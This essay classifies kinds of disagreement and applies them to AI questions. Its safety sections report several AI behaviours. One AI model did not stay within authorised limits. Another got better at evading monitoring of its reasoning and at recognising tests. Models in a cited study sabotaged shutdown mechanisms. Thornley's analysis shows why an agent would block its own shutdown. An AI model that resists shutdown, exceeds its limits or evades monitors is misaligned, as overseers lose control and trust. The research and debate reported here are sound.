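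On the charter's definition, evidence about work matters more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including a newer version of Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees. One employer's tasks can't represent most of the economy, and Epoch's standard may be high. Still, the result would be surprising if Astra's successors outperformed people at most valuable work.

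Some critics questioned whether OpenAI's numbers could be trusted. Live Science reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, while the published version gave 99.9. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the change to "benchmaxxing", or repeatedly rerunning a test with small changes to get the highest score. ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6 per cent with its reasoning effort at maximum and 99.9 per cent two settings lower, so OpenAI may have switched from one result to the other. Picking the best of several runs can exaggerate a model's ability, but the difference here is tiny compared with the gap between the two harnesses.

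The September dispute is therefore mainly about whether success in tests carries over to other work, and more evidence can help settle that. If two people agreed about that too and kept arguing, they would probably be negotiating how to use the word "AGI". People have long used it to name the point at which everything changes, so someone who applies it to Astra may be urging others to celebrate, invest or be afraid.

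### Is this model safe enough to release?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Its Critical level in cybersecurity is one above High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

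On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began to release it. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's own account of the designation. Giving a model the most alarming label available and releasing it in the same week is less odd than it seems once we separate what the tests found, what the threshold means and how much risk the company accepted.

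How well Astra attacks computer systems is an empirical question, but a test's result depends on its conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break through. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke through in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than the researchers intended, though no passwords.

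Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the models ran without the guardrails in the public versions, so a member of the public could not simply ask for the same attack. The institute described its results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more. The tests don't show how much more the models can do or how well the guardrails would stop an attacker.

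The threshold's wording creates a separate difficulty, because the definition of Critical depends on how well defended a target is. Mathur describes the simulated network as weakly defended, though with stronger security controls. He also reports the institute's conclusion that the models can compromise a *hardened* network, one deliberately made more secure. Two people could watch every run and still disagree about whether Zero Energy was the sort of target the framework covers. Another test won't settle that, but OpenAI can decide it for its own rules.

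Saying "cannot rule out" also requires a judgement beyond the test results. OpenAI could say it of a model with a 2 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of being Critical. Treating every model with a 2 per cent chance as Critical would produce about 49 false alarms for each Critical model caught. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires the kind of judgement that Rudner thought scientists could not avoid.

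A similar problem arose at Anthropic in November. The company had promised stronger precautions once its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that it had not reached that threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, after 11 weeks inside the company, gave a best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.)

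Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the line, according to her statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR attributed only about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. A doubling reaches the line if all of the speed-up counts, but if only the part that AI caused counts, the figure is closer to 1.8, which falls just short. The wording matters because the best estimate is so close to the line, although METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could be well above or well below it under either reading.

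Even a clear result and a clear threshold would not settle whether to release a model. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the High level can be released, but only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much risk may remain, so somebody has to weigh the possible harm against the drawbacks of holding the model back, as the council did with its decision threshold for floods.

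OpenAI's decisions about later models also show that the Critical label doesn't determine what it releases. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI objected to how the model behaved, not just to how capable it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the original model never went beyond its authorised target in a test using difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI normally uses, did so in 48 per cent of cases.

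OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was the company's first public model to reach High in self-improvement as well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than elsewhere, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence.

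OpenAI described the safeguards on the new models as its strongest yet. Mowshowitz did not expect its monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it mattered most. They largely agree on the test results, and neither objects to the Critical label. They disagree partly on an empirical question, whether the safeguards would work. But the framework's thresholds do not settle whether to go ahead with a release, and two people could disagree about that even if they agreed that it had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a serious attack and would help thousands of firms to repair their software.

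### Can an agent be both useful and willing to be shut down?

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. For example, an agent that does nothing never interferes with the button, but it also achieves no goals.

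Suppose an AI agent does run a warehouse. If nobody presses the button, it will fill 100 orders by closing time. If somebody presses it at noon, it will have filled 40. The designers might want all of the following to be true:

1. The agent prefers filling more orders to filling fewer.
2. It is patient, so it will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.
3. Its preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
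4. Its preferences are consistent, and it acts on them.
5. It never tries to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

An agent that can influence the button will often be unable to satisfy all five. Thornley proves three theorems that explain why.

The first concerns agents that care whether somebody presses the button. It assumes that the agent's ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also assumes that the agent prefers better chances of getting what it wants, does not mind interfering with the button in itself, and plans ahead by working out what it would do later. Such an agent will stop people from pressing the button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will cause the button to be pressed if it prefers that. To prevent this interference, the designers need an agent with no preference either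 way.

The second theorem shows how hard that is if preferences are complete. The warehouse agent would have to be indifferent between filling 100 orders with the button unpressed and filling 40 with the button pressed at noon. If one more customer arrives, the agent has a reason to block the button, because it prefers 101 orders to 100 and so must also prefer 101 with the button unpressed to 40 with it pressed. If a customer cancels instead, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. The designers could make the agent indifferent on one particular day, but not on every day.

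The third theorem says that a patient agent, one that gives up a little now for more later, will also give something up to keep the chance of working later. Suppose blocking the button would take the time needed to fill ten orders, but would cut the chance of a shutdown at noon from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

| | Orders if it shuts down at noon | Orders if it works until closing | Expected orders |
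|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Block the button | 30 | 90 | 89.4 |

An agent that maximises expected orders will block the button, because blocking it yields an expected 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.4 orders. The more weight the agent puts on the afternoon, the more it will sacrifice in the morning to make sure it is still running then.

Thornley proposes giving up the third claim. The woman choosing between accounting and skydiving had no preference between them, and another £500 a year didn't change that. Thornley wants an agent that similarly has no preference between shorter and longer working lives. It would prefer 41 orders to 40 if it shuts down at noon, and 101 to 100 if it works until closing, but have no preference between any morning's work and any full day's. It would then compare the two rows of the table one column at a time. Leaving the button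 alone is better in both columns, so the agent would do that and still fill as many orders as it could.

A well-known drawback of incomplete preferences is that an agent can trade its way to something worse than it started with. For example, an agent might have a full day with 100 orders when somebody offers to swap it for a day with 40 orders and a shutdown at noon. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept, and it might then swap that for a full day with 99 orders. Thornley answers that the agent can remember what it has turned down and refuse anything worse. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen sets out formally how an agent can avoid such losses this way without making its preferences complete.

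John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a deeper worry in *Why Not Subagents?* They compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members could all expect to do better by making bargains in advance, and those bargains would make the committee behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences. A capable agent might therefore change itself in a way that brings back the shutdown problem. Petersen's work is a reason to doubt that such an agent would have to change itself this way, but whether a real system would do so is partly an empirical question.

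The proposal also works best if interfering with the button takes some time or effort. If blocking it took none, the agent would have no reason to block it but also no reason not to. Thornley argues that resistance nearly always takes at least a little time or effort. Designers would also have to decide what counts as shutdown. If being crushed by a forklift counted, the agent might not get out of the way.

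Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, give up the fifth claim instead. They suggest an agent whose only final goal is to shut down. People would keep the button out of its reach and press it once the agent had done something useful. The agent might threaten people to make them press the button, but they could at least end the threat by pressing it. An agent that wants to keep running, by contrast, would have a reason to hide its plans.

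The theorems are mathematics, which fits poorly into the four kinds. Whether the question is paradoxical depends on how plausible the five claims are. It would be a severe paradox for somebody who thought every rational agent must have complete preferences, but that claim is the easiest to doubt because of people like the woman with two careers. If no agent can satisfy every requirement perfectly, designers must also decide how much usefulness to give up.

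How existing systems behave is an empirical question. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases up to 97 per cent of the time. These models may not have the stable preferences that the theorems assume, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the theorems.

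Whether anyone can train an agent to have the preferences that Thornley describes is also an empirical question. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, he and his colleagues tried this with very simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. They rewarded the agents in a way that discouraged always choosing the same length of life. The agents learned to vary between shorter and longer lives while collecting coins effectively in each. An agent with access to a company's computers would have many more ways to interfere with its shutdown than one on a grid.

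## Whether the label should change how a question is handled

An engineer can measure how often an AI system resists shutdown, but she has no special authority over how much usefulness people should give up for a system that doesn't resist. If that is right, the kind of question should affect how people answer it and who has the final say. The main objections are that decisions often can't wait, that the label can itself cause a dispute, and that most real questions are of more than one kind.

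### A tornado and a vote on abortion

Roger Pielke, who studies how governments use science, contrasts two kinds of politics in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A review in American Scientist (2008) describes his thought experiment. In it, you are in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone shouts that a tornado is approaching fast, and the group has to decide whether to go to the basement. Everyone wants to survive, so they need to know when and where the tornado will strike, and how hard.

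David Pannell's *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) adds a second option, a special shelter some distance from the basement. The basement is fairly safe and the shelter is completely safe, but anyone the tornado catches on the way to the shelter will probably die. Suppose the tornado is certain to hit, and would kill 2 per cent of people in the basement and 80 per cent of those caught in the open. The shelter is then the better choice if the chance of being caught on the way is below 2.5 per cent, since 80 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 2 per cent. A good forecast of when the tornado will arrive could therefore settle what to do.

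Now the same people have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community. Pielke argues that no amount of new knowledge could make the two sides agree. Pannell thinks that if a scientist offered relevant facts, one side would probably use them to strengthen a position it already held. According to Pannell, Pielke does not consider either kind of politics better than the other.

The tornado question is mostly empirical, because the people in the auditorium already agree about what they want. The abortion question needs a decision, although a moral realist would say it also has a true answer. The four kinds of question can each be handled differently, as follows.

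| Kind of question | What to do | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Gather evidence and test it | People who know the evidence, provided others can check their work |
| Conventional | Look up the rule, or agree on a standard if usage varies | Whoever maintains the rule |
| Decision-requiring | Compare the options and choose | The people the choice affects, or their representatives |
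| Paradoxical | Work out which claim costs least to give up | Nobody in particular, though specialists may understand the costs better |

Koçak and colleagues similarly match methods to kinds of disagreement about AI. They expect forecasts to change as evidence accumulates, and they expect research and critical tests to narrow disagreements about causes. For disagreements about definitions and values, they recommend translation, negotiation or reframing, which means presenting a proposal in terms of what the other side cares about.

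### What the wrong label costs

In 2011 the Obama administration overruled a scientific advisory committee on whether girls under 17 could safely buy the morning-after pill over the counter. Pielke (2011) thought the administration did not want to enter an election year having just made the pill available to 13-year-olds, and that it found science easier to appeal to than values. If he is right, the administration presented its choice as a scientific finding, and parents and doctors who disagreed had to argue about the pill's safety, which was not the real reason for the decision.

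Scientists can do the same thing when they narrow other people's options while claiming to give purely technical advice, which Pielke calls *stealth issue advocacy*. *Devaluing Science*, a review of his book in The New Atlantis, explains that if this leads the public to see scientific conclusions as an extension of scientists' politics, science will gradually lose influence on policy, including on questions it could have settled.

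Experts may also argue over a question that matters less than it seems. *Self-Segregation of Scientists by Political Predispositions* (Pielke, 2006) describes how a free-market group promoted scientists who thought global warming had little effect on hurricanes, while an environmental group promoted scientists who thought it was the main reason for an increase in hurricane activity. The scientific debate was legitimate, and some of those involved expected it to last at least a decade. But the climate scientist Kerry Emanuel and nine colleagues from both sides stated that the main hurricane problem was the growth of population and wealth on vulnerable coasts. Officials could decide where to allow building without knowing which side was right about global warming's effect on hurricanes.

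The opposite mistake is to treat a testable claim as a matter of values. Suppose two managers argue about whether their company should open a nursery for employees' children. One thinks it would help parents a great deal, and the other thinks it would hardly help. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, point out that an observer who assumes everyone expects the same consequences may wrongly conclude that one manager cares less about parents. The company might then hold a workshop on its values instead of asking parents whether a nursery would help them.

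American Scientist's reviewer gives the more serious example of discrimination by skin colour, which people once regarded as a matter of lifestyle or values alone. Biologists now say that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability or behaviour, so anyone who defended discrimination by citing such differences was making a false factual claim. There were already good moral objections to discrimination, but the evidence removed one of the excuses for it.

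Koçak and colleagues worry that something similar could happen to debates about AI. Disagreements that are now mainly about forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts over identity and values, and people would then lose the chance to resolve them with evidence.

Dismissing a definition as mere semantics can also do harm. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some of the members, and a disproportionate 40 per cent of these were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a task. At a lower threshold, the software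 accepts weaker resemblances as matches, so it makes more false matches.

Repeating the test at Amazon's recommended setting would show how many mistakes the system makes there. But Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides also had different ideas of protection. Amazon judged the system by what it had agreed with its customers, and the ACLU by whether it would protect vulnerable members of the public. The two could agree about every false match and still disagree about whether the system was safe. The meaning of "safe" that a city adopts may determine whether its police can use the system.

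People can also give up too soon by declaring a problem a paradox. An embryo develops gradually, so choosing one day on which it gains legal protection looks as arbitrary as choosing the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. In Britain, the Warnock report of 1984 nevertheless proposed a limit of 14 days. Researchers may carry out regulated experiments on an embryo only before then. American Scientist's reviewer reports that people think the limit served both science and the public. Researchers could work under it even though it did not settle what anyone owes a thirteen-day-old embryo.

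### Three ways for "safe" to be vague

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) attribute much of the disagreement about AI safety to vagueness. They link three philosophical views of vagueness, which also come up in discussions of the sorites paradox, to three ways of responding to disputes about AI.

| View of vagueness | What it implies about "safe" | Response |
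|---|---|---|
| *Epistemicism* | There is an exact answer that people do not yet know | Learn people's preferences by observing what they do |
| *Semantic indeterminism* | The answer depends on how a community uses the word | Define fair outcomes and measure them |
| *Ontic incomparabilism* | No single description of the world or ranking of values is the right one | Refuse systems that impose one |

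Dobbe and colleagues associate the first response with researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that some behaviour is hard to observe, and that observing it closely enough may amount to surveillance.

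The second response is common among researchers who study bias in software. They have produced many definitions of fairness and tools for measuring it, but they often use "fair" more narrowly than other people do. The third response has led critics to reject some systems altogether, and one has compared facial recognition to plutonium. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can show people what a more just alternative would look like.

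They think each response deals with only part of the problem, and that mathematics alone can't resolve the rest. Suppose a government uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims in two towns, each with 100 claims. Fifty claims are fraudulent in the first town and 10 in the second. In both towns the software flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones.

| | First town | Second town |
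|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest claims flagged | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 11% | 53% |

An honest claimant is equally likely to be flagged in either town, which seems fair. But most flags in the second town are wrong, which seems unfair to the people flagged there. The arithmetic shows that the government can't have both kinds of equality with this software, but it doesn't show which kind matters more.

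Dobbe and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing uncertainty from indeterminacy. Engineers may be *uncertain* about a standard that people already share, in which case they can try to learn it from data. A question is *indeterminate* when people have no shared standard for a new system. More data about what they already think will not supply one, so somebody has to work one out with them. An indeterminate question is much like a decision-requiring one.

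They add three other reasons. No model includes everything that matters, so later developers have to organise their work around that limitation. Engineers who fix the objective at the start may settle questions that people should have discussed later, after seeing how the system affected them. Safety depends on how the software, its operators and the surrounding institutions interact, so a proof about the software covers only part of the system.

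Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers look for hard choices throughout a project, using Ruth Chang's idea that options can be on a par. At the start, including more people may make it harder to agree on workable requirements. Designers then have to decide what information the model should use, when both including and omitting something can do harm. They also have to decide how to test the system, because it may meet its specification and still behave badly among real people. Once it is in use, people need to be able to stop using it or get it changed. Dobbe and colleagues want those affected to be able to object at every stage, and they want developers to keep open the option of not building the system.

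The philosophical views and the practical responses match only loosely. An epistemicist may think that nobody can ever find the exact boundary, so she has no particular reason to expect that watching people will reveal what "safe" means. But the argument about formal methods does not depend on this match, because the example of the two towns works whichever theory of vagueness is true.

The proposal also leaves open what happens if people keep disagreeing. Dobbe and colleagues say that nobody solves social problems permanently, and they acknowledge concerns that organisations increasingly use public participation for show. A company could hold a meeting, record every objection and release the system anyway. Asking the right people helps only if their answers can change what the company does.

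### When there is no time to sort the question

In a 2007 column, Pielke uses a child's fever to illustrate four roles for an expert. A doctor could publish a study showing that ibuprofen reduces fevers, answer the parents' questions about ibuprofen and paracetamol, hand them a packet and tell them to use it, or explain all the options, including waiting. Pielke thinks publishing and answering questions suit cases where people share values and the uncertainty is manageable, while recommending a treatment and explaining the options suit cases where values conflict or experts disagree. A doctor treating a very sick child, however, doesn't have time to classify questions.

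But if the child is close to death, Pielke says, the parents may ask the doctor to do whatever is necessary. She then takes over every part of the decision, whatever its label. This is reasonable mainly because she and the parents want the same thing, as the people in the auditorium do. If the parents had religious objections to a treatment, she would need to know that even in an emergency.

The label is also useful after the emergency. A council that evacuated a village that didn't flood can ask whether the forecast was poor or whether it set its decision threshold too low. A better river gauge would help with the first problem but not the second. OpenAI had to decide whether to release its recent models before anyone could be sure that the safeguards would work. It can keep testing them afterwards, and others can separately question how much risk it chose to accept.

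Someone who benefits from an unexamined choice may also use an emergency as an excuse to postpone discussing it, and then never discuss it. Setting a date to review the decision makes this harder.

### Who gets to apply the label

Whoever applies the label may gain power over the answer. An official who calls a choice "technical" can give it to a committee of experts, and a politician who calls a claim "a matter of values" can ignore the evidence against it. People who expect to lose under one label therefore have a reason to argue for another.

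Even commentators with no obvious stake disagree about how to classify issues. Pannell calls climate change an obvious case of scientists treating a conflict of values as if it were a tornado. The American Scientist reviewer cites it to show that knowledge can move a choice the other way, since people increasingly disapprove of carbon-consuming habits they once tolerated. The reviewer's broader objection is that the line between the two kinds of politics keeps shifting as people learn more.

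Splitting the question makes the disagreement less serious. How much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is an empirical question, while how much people alive now should give up for people born in 2100 requires a decision. Research on the first question has helped people consider the second, because they can't weigh a harm they don't know about, but the second still requires a decision.

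A sensible safeguard is to let people challenge a label that would put them at a disadvantage. Anyone who calls a question empirical should have to name the observation that would settle it, or the rule that would if they call it conventional. If an official calls the safety of a facial recognition system a purely technical matter, the ACLU could ask which measurement shows how many false matches are acceptable. This won't stop powerful people from abusing labels, but it gives their opponents a specific question to ask. Abandoning labels would not help much, because officials would still decide which questions to send to experts, without having to explain why.

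### Handling a question in parts

The objection that most real questions are mixed is correct, but it is mainly a reason not to put one label on a whole dispute. Pannell describes Pielke's two cases as extremes. Many people would place a question such as whether to build a nuclear power station somewhere between them, and different people can handle its parts.

Those people's work is harder to keep separate. According to American Scientist's reviewer, researchers who study science and politics have found that values affect how scientists collect and organise information. A hydrologist who forecasts flood depth at the town hall has made a choice that matters to people in a caravan park on lower ground. If the council receives only her finished forecast, it may never notice that she left out the caravan park.

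This is a good reason to let the two kinds of work inform each other, as the US National Research Council recommended in a 1996 report on risk. The villagers can say which places matter to them before the hydrologist starts, and she can tell them if a place they didn't mention is likely to flood. She would still have more authority than they do on how high the water will rise.

The reviewer also disputes Pielke's view that experts should usually widen the range of options. When people are deadlocked over values, a negotiated expert consensus may do more good by narrowing the options, as the Warnock limit did. Experts can openly present their proposal as a compromise rather than a conclusion from the evidence, and leave Parliament to accept or reject it.

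### Whether a diagnosis helps the people arguing

The argument so far is that correct labels help someone managing a dispute. They might also help the people having it, but a brief search found no experiment in which researchers told disputants what kind of disagreement they had and then measured whether this helped. The closest studies test parts of the idea.

Koçak and colleagues (2023) tested whether observers could recognise what kind of disagreement they were seeing. They showed 95 Americans a short conversation between two managers about a workplace nursery. In one version the managers argued about consequences, such as absenteeism and legal liability. In the other they argued about whether the company should act like a family and whether it was fair to spend money on only some employees. The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much each kind of difference explained the disagreement.

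| What the managers argued about | Rating for consequences | Rating for values |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| Values | 3.26 | 3.54 |

The observers easily recognised the argument about consequences. When the managers argued about values, the observers thought consequences explained the disagreement almost as well. They also considered the two arguments equally hard to resolve.

Later experiments gave mixed results on whether disagreements about values look harder to resolve than disagreements about consequences. In one with 463 participants, the disagreement about consequences looked harder to resolve. The researchers then redesigned their measures, tested 475 more people, and reported the opposite. The disputants in all these studies were fictional, so the results show only what observers think.

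In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) studied people who were actually negotiating. They gave pairs of negotiators issues that involved both values and interests. Some pairs discussed their values first, and others concentrated on their interests apart from their values. In a third condition, the negotiators' interests followed directly from their values. Pairs in each of the first two conditions reached more resolutions than pairs in the third, and those who discussed values first were more cooperative than those who concentrated on interests.

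This suggests that it helps to separate the parts of a mixed dispute, but the researchers did the separating, so the negotiators did not have to work out what kind of dispute they had. The discussion of values may also have helped by letting people get to know and like each other. Druckman's 1991 follow-up, also called *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, reported two further experiments in which negotiators were less willing to compromise when they liked each other less or were less familiar with each other.

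Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, tested whether the best intervention depends on the kind of conflict. They had 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values, with one of three interventions or none. Pairs negotiating over values generally reached worse joint outcomes. But when the intervention had negotiators affirm the other party, pairs negotiating over values did better than those negotiating over resources. A mediator who could tell the two kinds of conflict apart would therefore have a reason to handle them differently.

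None of this shows that the mediator should announce the diagnosis. Koçak and colleagues cite research in which people who saw their preferences as moral were less tolerant of those who disagreed. Telling two managers that they have a clash of values could therefore make them more stubborn. It might also relieve them, if each had thought the other was ignoring the facts. A simple experiment would be to give the correct diagnosis to a random half of a group of arguing pairs and compare how the two halves fare.

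Both sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk learned a good deal about why they disagreed but barely changed their estimates, which suggests that the benefits of diagnosing a disagreement may be modest. In their study of the podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues claim only that a diagnosis can help observers and policymakers, and perhaps not the people arguing.

### Building AI before the philosophy is finished

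In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai considers what might happen if people build powerful AI while important philosophical questions are still open. Dai thinks a good long-term future depends on getting many of these questions right, and lists five ways AI could still turn out well.

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
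3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI systems are *corrigible*, which means that they let their users correct them. They protect the users who care about philosophy, and enough of these users eventually find the answers.

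The options differ in when people have to commit to an answer. Suppose nobody knows how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster. Under the first option, the designers have to choose an answer before they build the system. Under the last two, people can use a provisional answer and change it later. That seems a strong reason to prefer them, but Dai expects all five to be difficult. Companies and countries compete, so they may not agree to stop, and an AI system meant to protect its users' values might change them.

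One commenter calls this an argument from lack of imagination, because there may be other ways for things to go well. Dai replies that if people have worked on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. This seems fair, although the evidence is weaker if only a few people have tried.

The commenter also gives the example of Soviet physicists, who rejected a whole approach for years because of a mathematical fault that seemed unavoidable. Quantum electrodynamics, a theory of this type, nevertheless became the most precise in physics, and the commenter says it is still mathematically inconsistent. AI researchers might likewise make good progress without settling every philosophical problem. But physicists could check their theory against experiments, and it is much less clear how anyone would discover a mistake about what people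 ought to value.

Another commenter asks whether a fairly good future requires so much philosophy, even if the best possible one does. Dai accepts that there is a significant chance it doesn't, but thinks relying on luck is unwise when the aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

A third objection is that corrigible AI could help people solve the philosophical problems, including how to keep AI from corrupting their values. The critic says that a good argument against this would change their mind about the priorities. Dai worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because there is more money in technology. The critic thinks the gap between the two might narrow, because people are so bad at philosophy that machines have more room to improve on them, but calls this intuition fragile.

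Part of this crux is empirical, since researchers could measure how quickly AI systems improve at technological and philosophical work. They could test technological work by checking whether a device works or a program runs, but they would have to decide what counts as progress in philosophy before they could measure it. Dai points out that understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem.
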